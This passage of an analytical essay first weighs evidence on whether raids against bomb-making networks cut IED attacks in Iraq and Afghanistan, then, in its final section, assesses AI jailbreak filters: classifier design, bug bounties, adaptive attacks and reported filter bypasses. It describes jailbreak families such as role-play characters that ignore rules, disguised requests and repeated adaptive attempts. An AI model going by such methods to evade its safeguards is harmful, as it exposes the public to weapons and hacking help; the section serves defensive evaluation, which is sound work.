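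The comparison with German submarines is weaker when it comes to replacing losses. A cell could hire another bomb planter for a small sum, whereas Germany needed a shipyard and a trained crew to replace a submarine. Planters were also harder to identify, because a man digging beside a road might be a farmer.

The Allies also relied on convoys with escorts, which had greatly reduced losses in the First World War and were essential again in the Second. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison likened the problem to "lifting an immense jellyfish", which took many hands working together. The history supports combining protection, attack and careful analysis, and gives little reason to favour raids over clearance. It also suggests that JIEDDO's poor records were a serious handicap, because the scientists' improvements depended on knowing which attacks had worked. According to Sadowski, commanders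 in Iraq let JIEDDO assess its work there only after surveys had shown how badly soldiers and Marines wanted better information about IEDs.

### Killing, detention and mistakes

A raid on the wrong house can kill a family, which is a far more serious mistake than a patrol losing an hour because it took rubbish for a bomb. In February 2010, an American special operations team looking for insurgents raided a home near Gardez, in eastern Afghanistan, where a family was celebrating a birth. The team killed a police commander, his brother (a prosecutor) and three women, two of them pregnant. NATO at first denied that its forces had killed the women and accepted responsibility only in April.

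Such errors add up at TF-714's pace of 300 raids a month. Shultz gives no error rate, but a hypothetical rate of one in ten would have meant raiding 30 innocent households every month. A faster cycle also leaves less time to check a tip or a name before soldiers act on it, so the speed that made the raids effective may also have made mistakes more likely.

The law limited whom troops could kill. 2009 guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross treats planting a bomb as direct participation in hostilities, which makes a civilian a lawful target while he is doing it. It does not count buying, smuggling or assembling the parts as direct participation. On that reading, troops could arrest a civilian who built bombs or supplied parts, but could not kill him for that work alone. The US government takes a broader view of direct participation. If the Red Cross is right, the people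 who were hardest to replace often had the most legal protection from attack.

Arrest avoided some of these problems, and prisoners could be questioned and tried, but detention created others. By 2006, the Pentagon had disciplined 34 members of the special operations task force in Iraq for mistreating prisoners. Wrongful arrests could also turn families and neighbours against the coalition, which needed them to report bombs and bomb makers.

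The tools for attacking networks could also be used later for other purposes. TF-714 worked closely with an Iraqi special operations force that had become highly capable. As American troops withdrew, Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki increasingly used that force against his political enemies.

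## Did attacking the network reduce bombings?

Attacking the network probably helped reduce bombings in Iraq, but mostly after large numbers of insurgents had changed sides and could tell American troops where to look. For almost a year before that, special operations forces had carried out raids at a very high pace while attacks kept rising. In Afghanistan, American casualties fell mainly because Afghan soldiers and police took over the dangerous work.

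### The case for the raids

The main evidence that the raids reduced bombings is their timing. With the fusion centre's help, troops killed or captured 691 people over 18 months. That period included June 2007, when, according to Shell, IED attacks in Iraq began to fall steeply. The monthly number of incidents was about 94% lower in 2010 than in 2007.

According to The Nation's *The Secret Behind the Surge*, the journalist Bob Woodward wrote that secret operations against individual insurgents were "very possibly" the biggest factor in reducing violence, ahead of the extra troops that President Bush sent in 2007. But he and his editors considered the details too sensitive to print, so readers can't check the claim.

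The 691 people come to about 38 a month, or an average of one from each of Iraq's 160 or so known cells every four months. Losing a builder could have hurt a cell badly, but the total doesn't show how many builders it includes. It probably also leaves out many of the people TF-714 caught.

TF-714's record makes it hard to give the raids most of the credit for reducing bombings. In June 2006 American forces killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, and by August the task force had reached 300 raids a month. *The ABCs of HVT* (Frankel, 2011), a study of "high-value targeting", puts attacks on coalition forces at roughly 950 in the week before Zarqawi died, over 1,400 a week three months later, and nearly 1,600 a week by May 2007. IED use rose similarly.

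Those counts cover every insurgent group, and Zarqawi led only part of the insurgency. Attacks might also have risen faster without the raids. But if raids at that pace were enough to reduce bombings, they should have shown some effect before the following summer. Something else probably changed in 2007, and two large changes came at about the right time.

### The surge and the Awakening

One was the "surge", which added about 30,000 American troops. Their new commander, General David Petraeus, moved soldiers from large bases into small ones among the population, had them patrol more on foot, and made protecting Iraqi civilians their job. IED explosions fell to the level of late 2004 after an offensive began on 15 June 2007, and the Washington Examiner's *How They Did It* credits that offensive with the drop.

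The other change was the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes and insurgent groups turned against their former ally, al-Qaeda in Iraq. It began in Anbar province in autumn 2006 and spread across central Iraq the next year. The United States paid members, who became known as the Sons of Iraq, $300 a month each. By the end of 2007 there were about 100,000 members, many of them former insurgents. Even if only a tenth had fought for the insurgency, the Awakening removed about 10,000 fighters from it, more than ten times the 691 people whom troops killed or captured.

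In *Testing the Surge*, Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro tried to separate these explanations. They used 193,264 military reports of violent incidents from February 2004 to December 2008 and interviewed 70 coalition officers who had served in the most violent parts of the country. The reports cover shootings, mortar attacks and other violence as well as IEDs.

They also considered whether violence fell because Shia militias and Sunni fighters had driven each other out of mixed neighbourhoods, leaving nobody to attack. This explanation fits the evidence poorly. Much of the violence was in Anbar, which was almost entirely Sunni to begin with. In Baghdad, Shia militias that had emptied one district of Sunnis went on to attack the next, and many Sunni districts remained when the violence fell.

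The Awakening probably could not have spread without American protection. Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaeda in Iraq four times between 2004 and early 2006. In one attempt, 17 tribal elders in Anbar sent their men to join the police. Al-Qaeda bombed a recruitment drive, killing 70 people. Within weeks it had killed almost half of the elders and the group had disbanded. Biddle and colleagues think at least three of the four attempts failed mainly because the defectors could not survive such counterattacks.

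To find out whether the surge could have worked without the Awakening, they looked at 38 military areas where they knew when the Sons of Iraq had formed. They measured the trend in violence for the three months before and after that date, as a share of each area's worst month. On average, violence was falling by 2.5 percentage points a month before the Sons of Iraq formed and by 5.8 points a month afterwards. In an area with 100 incidents in its worst month, the monthly count would have been falling by two or three before and by almost six after. The trend improved in 24 of the 38 areas.

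They calculate that at the slower rate, violence at the end of the surge in mid-2008 would have been no lower than in mid-2006. They conclude that Iraq needed both the surge and the Awakening. Troops protected the defectors, who shrank the insurgency by leaving it and told the troops where to find the remaining insurgents. As the Sunni threat receded and more American brigades became free to fight Shia militias, the largest of those militias declared a ceasefire in August 2007.

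This before-and-after test could pick up a national change that would have happened anyway, because total violence in Iraq began to fall in May 2007, around the time many of the Sons of Iraq groups formed. In the paper's own figures, the trend improved in 14 of the 18 areas where groups formed before August 2007. Where they formed later, it improved in only 10 of 20 areas, as would be expected by chance, and the average decline did not speed up at all.

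Biddle and colleagues could reply that the later areas had less violence left to reduce, or that some of them had unusually many troops. The trend improved in 14 of the 15 areas where violence was still above half its peak when the Sons of Iraq formed. A national turning point would produce the same result, so the statistics alone can't settle the matter. The four failed attempts and the officers' accounts of what the defectors did are better evidence that the two changes depended on each other.

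The study does not test the effect of raids, and it mentions targeting leaders as a rival explanation only in a footnote. But raids are an important part of its account, because former insurgents knew who belonged to al-Qaeda in Iraq, where its safe houses and bomb workshops were, and where it had planted roadside bombs. With that information, a raid was far more likely to hit the right house, and a clearance patrol knew where to dig. This would explain why hundreds of raids a month seemed to achieve so little in 2006 and may have achieved much more a year later.

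### Attacks in the weeks after a raid

The best-known evidence that raids backfired comes from a secret American study in 2007, which outsiders know about mostly through the reporting of one journalist, Andrew Cockburn. His article *The Kingpin Strategy* (American Empire Project, 2015) describes the work of Rex Rivolo, an analyst in an intelligence cell at the Baghdad headquarters of General Ray Odierno, who ran day-to-day operations in Iraq.

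Rivolo studied 200 local insurgent leaders whom American forces had killed or captured between June and October 2007. Over the next 30 days, attacks rose by 40% within three kilometres of a leader's base and by 20% within five kilometres, a typical cell's territory. He told Odierno that the strategy was "counter-productive and needs to be re-evaluated". He thought attacks rose because each group replaced its leader at once, nearly always with someone younger and more aggressive who wanted to prove himself.

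These figures imply that the increase was very local. If attacks were spread evenly over the area, a rise of 40% in the inner circle and 20% overall would mean a rise of only about 9% between three and five kilometres out. The increase is more striking because attacks across Iraq were falling during those months. Both trends are possible because a month of extra attacks around each of 200 places could easily be too small to offset a national decline.

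It is harder to tell whether the raids caused the extra attacks. Cockburn mentions no comparison with similar places that were not raided. Troops tend to raid where insurgents are becoming more active, so attacks there might have risen anyway. Troops may also patrol more heavily after a raid, which gives insurgents more targets. A 30-day window is also too short to show whether a cell was weaker six months later.

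The secrecy makes this difficult to resolve. In *No More Mr. Nice Iranian Guy*, Cockburn (2026) writes that he obtained the study himself, and repeats the 40% figure. He says the data cover "several hundred killings", whereas his earlier article referred to 200 leaders killed or captured. The difference may be loose wording, but it matters if captures and killings have different effects. The finding is worth taking seriously as one analyst's result that other researchers have not been able to check.

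Records from the first six months of 2005 suggest that the effect on bombings depends on the kind of operation. The analysis compares how often coalition operations and IED attacks occurred close together in space and time with how often they would have if they were unrelated. Operations followed nearby IED attacks somewhat more often than expected by chance, and this pattern was more consistent than that of attacks following operations. So part of the link is that troops went where bombs had exploded.

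Insurgent attacks nearby were higher than expected in the medium to long term after less discriminate operations, and lower after operations that were more discriminate and reduced insurgents' capacity to fight. This association may not be causal, because commanders may have used blunter methods where they knew least and insurgents were strongest. Still, it is a reason to doubt that all raids have the same effect, and attacks were lower after the kind of operation that attacking the network was supposed to be.

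*Space-Time Granger Analysis of the War in Iraq*, by Linke, Witmer and O'Loughlin, studies the exchange of violence over a much longer period. It uses the American war logs that WikiLeaks published, which run from 2004 to 2009, and divides Iraq into squares about 10 kilometres across and time into three-day periods. It then applies a Granger test, which checks whether one side's next actions can be predicted better from both sides' recent actions than from its own alone.

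Across Iraq, violence by each side predicted later violence by the other, but coalition violence was the better predictor. Outside the cities, insurgent attacks in the same grid square were about 50% higher after coalition violence than they would otherwise have been. In Sunni areas, the insurgents' response spread to neighbouring squares, lasted about two weeks, and was stronger in poor districts than in richer ones.

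In Baghdad the pattern reversed, and the coalition reacted to insurgents more than insurgents reacted to the coalition. Linke and colleagues attribute this to the large number of troops in the capital. The Baghdad result weakens the argument that any use of force will provoke more attacks than it prevents.

A Granger test measures prediction, and one event can predict another without causing it. If troops begin an offensive in a district, the first day's fighting predicts the second day's, whether or not anyone is taking revenge. The logs also put everything the coalition started in one category, from a planned arrest to a firefight, so the results are better evidence about fighting in general than about raids on bomb makers.

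Both sides also kept returning to the same places for reasons unrelated to revenge. *The Battle for Baghdad* (Braithwaite and Johnson, 2014) divided the city into more than 3,000 squares and studied insurgent attacks over six months of 2005. Attacks were most likely in squares with many people, dense roads and military garrisons. These fixed features explained the location of attacks more consistently than recent attacks or coalition operations did. There will be many raids and many bombs around a garrison beside a busy road, even if neither causes the other.

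### Does removing leaders work in other wars?

Researchers who compare many wars disagree about whether removing insurgent leaders works, partly because they measure different things. Johnston (2010), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Leadership Decapitation in Counterinsurgency Campaigns*, makes the most careful case that it does. He collected 118 attempts to kill or capture the top leader of an insurgency, in 90 campaigns between 1974 and 2003. Forty-six of the attempts succeeded.

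Johnston compares campaigns in which an attempt to remove a leader succeeded with campaigns in which one narrowly failed, on the theory that luck often decides the outcome. If it does, the two groups should otherwise be alike. Russian agents, for example, once hid explosives in a car that was due to carry the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev, but a late change of plan put him in a different car. Comparing campaigns with and without such attempts could mislead, because governments may go after leaders when they are already winning or when they are desperate.

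Campaigns were about 27 percentage points more likely to end in a year when an attempt succeeded than in one when it failed, and governments were about 32 points more likely to win. Deaths were also lower, by roughly 60% in the versions of the analysis that took account of the previous year's deaths, though one of the four versions showed no significant effect.

The results for the number of attacks, the closest measure to the number of bombs planted, were inconclusive. Two versions of the analysis showed a significant fall, one showed almost no change and one showed a small rise. Johnston was more confident by the time he published *Does Decapitation Work?* (2012), which lists a reduction in attacks among its main findings. His policy brief for the Belfer Center adds that there is little evidence that killing or capturing leaders causes a violent backlash.

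Johnston's finding can be consistent with Rivolo's because the two men made different comparisons. A failed raid can anger a neighbourhood as much as a successful one. If it does, the anger cancels out when Johnston compares successes with failures, but would show up in Rivolo's count of attacks before and after. Johnston also tried to separate the effects of success and failure by matching years with attempts to similar years without them. Most of the benefit appeared to come from the successes, but he calls these results more speculative.

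Jenna Jordan, a political scientist, reached the opposite conclusion. The political science website Good Authority summarises her study of 298 cases between 1945 and 2004 in which a group lost a leader. Those groups collapsed no faster than others, and losing a leader may even have helped them last longer. Jordan counts the removal of a leader as a success if the organisation ends, so removing one would count as a failure if the network survived but planted half as many bombs, and could count as a success if the network broke up into several smaller ones that each planted bombs.

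Frankel examined 20 campaigns since the Second World War to see whether each, as a whole, achieved its strategic aim. Local forces succeeded in six of eight, and outside powers in three of twelve. He thinks local forces have better intelligence and understand the rivalries within a group. He adds that when an outside power succeeds, the local government gets none of the credit.

Twenty prominent campaigns are a small sample, and the local and outside forces faced different enemies. Frankel notes that nearly all the successes were against hierarchical groups with strong leaders. Peru's Shining Path, one such group, largely collapsed after police captured its founder. Iraq's insurgents were mostly decentralised and the Americans were outsiders, so both of his patterns predict poor results there.

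None of these studies measures the effect of what JIEDDO and TF-714 were mainly trying to do. Johnston's data stop in 2003 and cover only the most powerful person in each insurgency, whereas TF-714 went after middle managers. The nearest evidence is Brian Phillips's study of Mexico's drug gangs, which Good Authority also summarises. Violence fell only when the authorities arrested middle-ranking leaders rather than killing them. Even then, the fall was short-lived, and violence rose in the long term.

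Phillips's result supports TF-714's choice of targets and McChrystal's view that the raids had to continue. It gives weaker support to the idea that raids alone would lastingly reduce bombings.

### Afghanistan and the transfer of risk

Afghanistan had no equivalent of the Awakening. American forces attacked networks there too, but the number of bombs rose more than fivefold between 2007 and 2010. The raids may still have had some effect, since the growing number of foreign troops gave insurgents more targets, but it was too small to stop the bombing from spreading.

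Shell dates the turning point for coalition IED casualties in Afghanistan to 2013, five years later than in Iraq. By then Afghan forces had taken the lead, and IED attacks on them had more than doubled in a year. Attacks overall stayed high after 2012 and varied more with the seasons than from year to year. If raids had broken the networks, bombings of Afghans should have fallen as well. Insurgents seem to have kept planting bombs and hit whoever was now using the roads.

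The campaign would therefore look successful if judged by American casualties, even though the danger had only shifted to Afghans with worse protection. The transfer may have been the right policy, since the government in Kabul eventually had to defend itself, but it was not evidence that attacking the network worked.

American officials tried to copy the Sons of Iraq by arming Afghan villagers. Biddle and colleagues warned in 2012 against expecting the same result. In Iraq, whole groups of insurgents had changed sides, which weakened the insurgency and gave the coalition experienced allies who knew the remaining insurgents. The Afghan villagers had little training and no such knowledge, and they faced an insurgency as large as before.

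Handing over the roads protected American soldiers, but it probably also made the remaining attacks on the network less precise. Johnston (2012) argues in *Do Targeted Killings Work?* that such operations are only as effective as the intelligence behind them, and that American intelligence would shrink along with the American presence in both countries.

### Skills, retaliation and local cooperation

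Raids can affect bombing in at least three ways. They can remove people whose skills are scarce, provoke retaliation, and change whether local people help the bombers or inform on them. The same raid can have some effects that reduce bombings and others that increase them.

The argument about skills is plausible, and some cases support it. In August 2008 the coalition captured three propaganda specialists from an Iraqi Shia group that fired rockets into Baghdad. Websites linked to the group shut down and its propaganda declined. Frankel concludes that specialists, including bomb makers, can be harder to replace than leaders. *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan* (Wilner, 2010) examined the killings of four Taliban leaders and found that the group became less professional and less successful, and that its morale suffered.

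Researchers chose those few cases because somebody important had died. If the raids had steadily removed skilled bomb makers across Afghanistan, the bombs should have become less effective, but the share that exploded hardly changed in nine years. Losing skilled bomb makers is more likely to have mattered in Iraq, where some bombs were more complicated.

Lost skills and retaliation may also help explain why the evidence for each is mixed. McChrystal wanted to leave al-Qaeda in Iraq with younger and less experienced managers, and Rivolo complained that the new leaders were younger and more aggressive. Both could be right, since a cell under an aggressive but inexperienced leader might attack more often and do less damage each time. That would also fit Johnston's finding that deaths fell more clearly than attacks did.

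On retaliation, there is reasonable evidence that attacks rose briefly and locally after coalition violence, at least in Sunni areas. Rivolo's figures and those of Linke and colleagues both support this, though both could also reflect troops going to places where attacks were about to increase. It is much less clear that retaliation raises total attacks over a year or across a whole country.

Local cooperation has the best support. Linke and colleagues cite work by Luke Condra and Jacob Shapiro, who found that insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after coalition forces killed civilians and fell after insurgents killed civilians. Condra and Shapiro prefer the explanation that people tell the authorities less after the coalition harms them and more after the insurgents do. This explains both results, whereas revenge could explain the rise but not easily the fall.

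Braithwaite and Johnson cite research by Shapiro and Nils Weidmann showing that insurgent violence fell between 2005 and 2008 in areas where mobile phone coverage improved. Many people had expected phones to help the insurgents, who used them to organise attacks and set off bombs, but Shapiro and Weidmann suggest that phones helped the forces fighting the insurgents more. One possible reason is that residents could report a bomb by phone without being seen talking to a soldier.

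The Awakening is the largest example, since former insurgents provided more detailed information than bystanders could. But someone also had to act on the information and protect the people who gave it. Tips from Iraqis more than doubled between September 2006 and January 2007, yet bombings did not start to fall until the summer of 2007, when more troops were living in the neighbourhoods the tips came from. Even then, informers and defectors remained in danger. Insurgents used an IED in 2007 to kill Sheikh Sattar, the tribal leader who had started the Awakening.

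## How well do jailbreak filters hold up when attackers adapt?

The best filters have improved. On the most dangerous subjects, skilled testers who once got past them in minutes now need hours, and the filters cost far less to run than they did in early 2025. But no company has built one that stops every attacker. British government testers found weaknesses in every system they tried, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and the improvement varies by subject and company.

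### How a company builds a filter

Anthropic's first "constitutional classifiers" are a well-documented example. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a written list of rules for what the filter should block and allow. The chemistry rules, for instance, allow explanations of household chemicals and prohibit help with buying or purifying restricted ones.

The team used the rules to produce training examples. A language model with no safety training wrote requests covering each rule, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team then translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped some of them in known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of existing jailbreaks and had it write new ones. They added many ordinary requests so the classifiers would learn what harmless traffic looks like. When a new danger appears, the company can add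 a rule, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

The output classifier scores an unfinished answer by estimating how likely the finished one is to be harmful. If either this score or the input classifier's score exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. On a sample of red-team prompts, attackers succeeded about 14% of the time when the model's safety training was the only defense. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

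The company chooses the filter's threshold, which sets the balance between missed attacks and false positives. Suppose a company handles 10 million requests a day, of which 10 are dangerous. A filter that catches nine of them and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest will refuse about 5,000 harmless requests a day, or more than 500 for each dangerous one it stops. If the company can catch the tenth only by lowering the threshold until the filter wrongly blocks 0.5%, it will refuse another 45,000 harmless requests a day to stop one more dangerous one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the tenth request could lead to. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on wrongful refusals, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits.

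### The first large red-team test

Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants worked for 4,720 hours in total, with a plausible range of about 3,200 to 7,400. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail the model would have given without safeguards. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six questions across all of their reports combined.

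The prototype achieved this strong result while refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website, too much for any company to have sold it. A route clearance patrol would also miss few bombs if it stopped to dig at nearly half the stones it passed.

The contest's rules affected the result in both directions. Participants earned their money once an answer reached half of full detail, so they had little reason to push further. But some of the best reports mainly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected points. One report that seemed to answer everything relied on a software error that let the system keep sending text briefly after the classifier had flagged it. That error would have been as useful to an attacker as a flaw in the classifier. Similarly, some jammers in Iraq could have stopped the bomb but failed because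 troops weren't using them properly.

The team then built a version that was practical for a company to deploy, covering only chemical weapons. It raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The increase in refusals was small partly because this version covered so narrow a subject. With the rules from the red-team test, which also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method refused about 1.74% of traffic.

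No human red team had targeted the improved version when the paper came out. Anthropic has since written that a bug bounty on its first generation of classifiers produced one universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues had found none, so that jailbreak presumably came from a later contest.

Sharma and colleagues argue that a filter can prevent a lot of harm even if it lets some answers through, because making a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs help with most of them. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps is about 0.6%. Their own model also counts partial answers, and they present it only as an illustration. The model's weak point is its assumption that the steps are independent. An attacker can retry a failed step or look it up elsewhere, and a jailbreak that works for one step may well work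 for the next.

### The 2026 redesign

Anthropic's researchers kept attacking their own filters and found two families of jailbreak that the filters missed. Both worked because one classifier scored only the request and the other only the answer, and neither looked harmful by itself. The attacks also made the model less capable, lowering its score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% under one attack and 32% under another. But the size of the loss varied so much that Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find versions that did less damage to the model.

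Checking the request and the answer together made the filter harder to evade but increased the compute it needed by half, so its developers added a first stage that uses little compute.

In the final version, the first stage is a "linear probe". It takes numbers that the language model computes as it writes and combines them into a single score for how harmful the exchange looks. Because the model computes these numbers anyway, the probe adds very little computation. For one open-weight model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each piece of text, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which averages the probe's score with that of a full classifier.

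Averaging the probe and the classifier works better than using a pair of full classifiers because the probe and the classifier are less likely to make the same mistakes. Similarly, a dog might find a low-metal bomb that a second metal detector would miss.

The table compares the four designs that Cunningham and colleagues tested. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

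| Design | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: request and answer scored separately | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer scored together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final: two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

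The saving in compute is the clearest gain. If the old filter added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model, a filter that uses 3.5% of the old filter's compute adds a little under 1%, which fits Anthropic's figure of roughly 1%.

Most of the fall in refusals came from something other than the new architecture, perhaps a better choice of thresholds. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the old design in the table refused only 0.073% of traffic. The final design also refused slightly more than the two before it.

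The evidence of improved robustness is fairly good for the three newer designs combined but weak for the final one alone. If the final design were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would yield one vulnerability or none about 15% of the time. The three newer designs had a total of 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate, and an improvement that large would occur by chance only about 5% of the time. These calculations are rough because they treat attempts as independent, although one person may make thousands of similar ones. The team also changed the protected model between tests and, for the later designs, the questions and payments.

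Testers found four jailbreaks that got the model to answer all eight questions under the old design, after an average of 27 hours' work. They found one under the design that scored requests and answers together, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found such a jailbreak for either of the last two designs, although participants spent about 1,736 hours on the final design.

Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert red teamers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and a lot of effort. A thousand hours by bounty hunters may therefore be a weaker test than a much shorter attempt by specialists.

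Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic began using the new system outside the laboratory earlier in 2026.

### Fixed tests and persistent attackers

Most defences are tested only against a fixed set of known jailbreaks, not in a contest like Anthropic's. Developers also train their models and filters on well-known jailbreaks, so a defence may block those and still miss a new kind of attack.

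*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) provides a good example, though it concerns models' own refusals rather than filters. In one older family of attacks, the attacker asks the model to play a character who ignores the rules. These attacks achieved at least 95 of 100 harmful goals against Vicuna, an early open-weight model. Against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they achieved at most one, fewer than simply asking did. Luo and Han think developers had trained the newer models to resist those particular characters.

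A developer who tested only with that family would have reported nearly perfect protection. But the best attack from another family, which disguises the request, achieved 98 goals against GPT-4o and 60 against Claude Sonnet 4. It had 36 tries at each goal, while the older family had five. The extra tries alone can't explain the difference, since simply asking 36 times achieved only eight goals against GPT-4o and six against Claude Sonnet 4.

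Luo and Han also tested 15 defences against the most effective attacks. No defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations of defences acting at different stages gave substantial protection with little loss of usefulness. The tests used existing attacks, so the results don't show how well the combinations would hold up against someone who set out to beat them.

An attacker can keep trying even without new ideas. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026) measured how much retrying matters. Their attacker was a second language model that had up to ten attempts at each of 300 harmful goals and could read each reply before rewriting its prompt. The strongest defence added safety instructions around the user's message, then had the model reread its own answer and judge whether it was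 harmful.

On Qwen, a small open-weight model, a fixed set of prompts got past this defence 9.7% of the time, compared with 34% when there was no defence. When the attacker could make ten attempts, those figures rose to 45% and 74%. In the fixed test, the defence therefore stopped 71% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it stopped only 39% when the attacker had ten attempts. On the other model tested, the fixed test ranked two defences in the wrong order, so a developer who relied on it could have chosen the weaker one.

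Most of the rise came from making more attempts. An attacker that was told only that it had failed, and never saw a reply, still beat the defence on 41 of 100 sampled goals. However, the attacking model was small enough to run on a home computer, and a more capable one would probably learn more from the replies.

Trying repeatedly also had limits. If each attempt had an independent 9.7% chance of success, ten attempts would achieve about 64% of the goals, but the actual figure was 45%. Some goals must have stayed hard however often the attacker tried. The same effect worked against the patrols on the mined road with two kinds of bomb, but here it helps the defender.

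Bayoumi and colleagues had first tried a design that used less compute, in which a classifier decided which requests needed the defence at all. The classifier cleared 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. Anthropic's two-stage filters have the same potential weakness, since an exchange that the first stage misses never reaches the second. For their first two-stage version, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier red-teaming. About 10% of traffic then went to the second stage, which had to separate the attacks from the false positives.

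The layered defence also raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that researchers had written to resemble harmful ones, from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8% to 25.6% on the other model. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts, so the defence would wrongly refuse a smaller share of prompts in everyday use.

These were simple defences on small models, so the 45% figure can't be used to estimate how often attackers get past a commercial filter. The gap between fixed and adaptive tests appears in other defences too. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported that adaptive attackers had defeated 12 published defences. The 4.4% attack success rate against Anthropic's first-generation filter should be treated with the same caution, because nobody revised the attacks that failed. Sharma and colleagues did make that test harder than a rerun of old attacks by keeping some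 kinds of jailbreak out of the training data.

### How long experts need

The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI systems, measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, writes in *State of Jailbreaks* that for some models it went from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

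That steep rise doesn't apply to everything the models can do. Davies says his team needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. A company can therefore publish impressive test results for a new model the same week that people post its offensive answers online. The latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while those from others took about five hours.

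Davies attributes the improvement to companies' deliberate investment in blocking a few kinds of request. He found that scores on capability tests explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so more capable models aren't automatically more resistant. Subjects in which nobody invests will probably stay easy to jailbreak.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported in May 2026 that the institute's red team had recently got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. This figure doesn't continue the earlier series, because it concerns hacking rather than biology, but it gives no sign of another 40-fold rise.

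The 1,736 hours that bounty hunters spent on Anthropic's final design add up the work of many people, most of whom found nothing serious. The institute's figures of six or seven hours measure something different, the time one team took to succeed. The person who found the final design's only high-risk vulnerability needed 30 hours. The institute's testers also have more experience and better tools than most bounty hunters.

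Those tools make expert hours an unreliable measure of a filter's strength. The Star describes the institute's team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to one system until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. Better software could reduce the time an expert needs even if the filter stayed the same. The reported rise in hours might understate how much the filters improved, because the testers' methods were improving too. But the hours could fall quickly if somebody automated more of the search.

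General Metz's standard for IEDs was that attacks should become too costly and risky to be worthwhile. By that standard, seven hours of work is a modest obstacle for a criminal group that can hire an expert, because it amounts to one day's pay. The obstacle is much larger for an amateur, because someone who needs a chatbot's help with basic biology probably can't do a professional red teamer's work either, though they wouldn't need to if an expert shared a jailbreak that still works.

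### Patches and bounties

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters against hacking and biological misuse. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) states that users had got around the hacking restriction. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an early claim of this kind.

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the filter. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone. It then trained a new classifier that, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The model returned on 1 July.

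By then Anthropic accepted that the Amazon researchers had bypassed the filter. It argued that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get elsewhere, because every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in calling the problem minor, but Amazon and the government also had the evidence and could check the claim. Anthropic also says that testers at the Commerce Department examined the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong.

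Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that thousands of hours of red-teaming had produced no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but that somebody would probably find one eventually. Anthropic aimed to make ordinary jailbreaks narrow and universal ones very hard to develop, and to use monitoring to catch those that worked.

The patch took less than three weeks, whereas JIEDDO allowed at least four months just to find and develop a countermeasure. But the 99% figure comes from a test against one known technique, which overstates robustness because an adaptive attacker would change the technique. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

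As with bombs on a mined road, the average number of working jailbreaks equals the rate at which attackers find them multiplied by how long each one lasts. If attackers find one a week and each works for four weeks, four are usable on average. Fixing each one in two weeks cuts that number to two, and so does a filter that halves the rate at which attackers find them.

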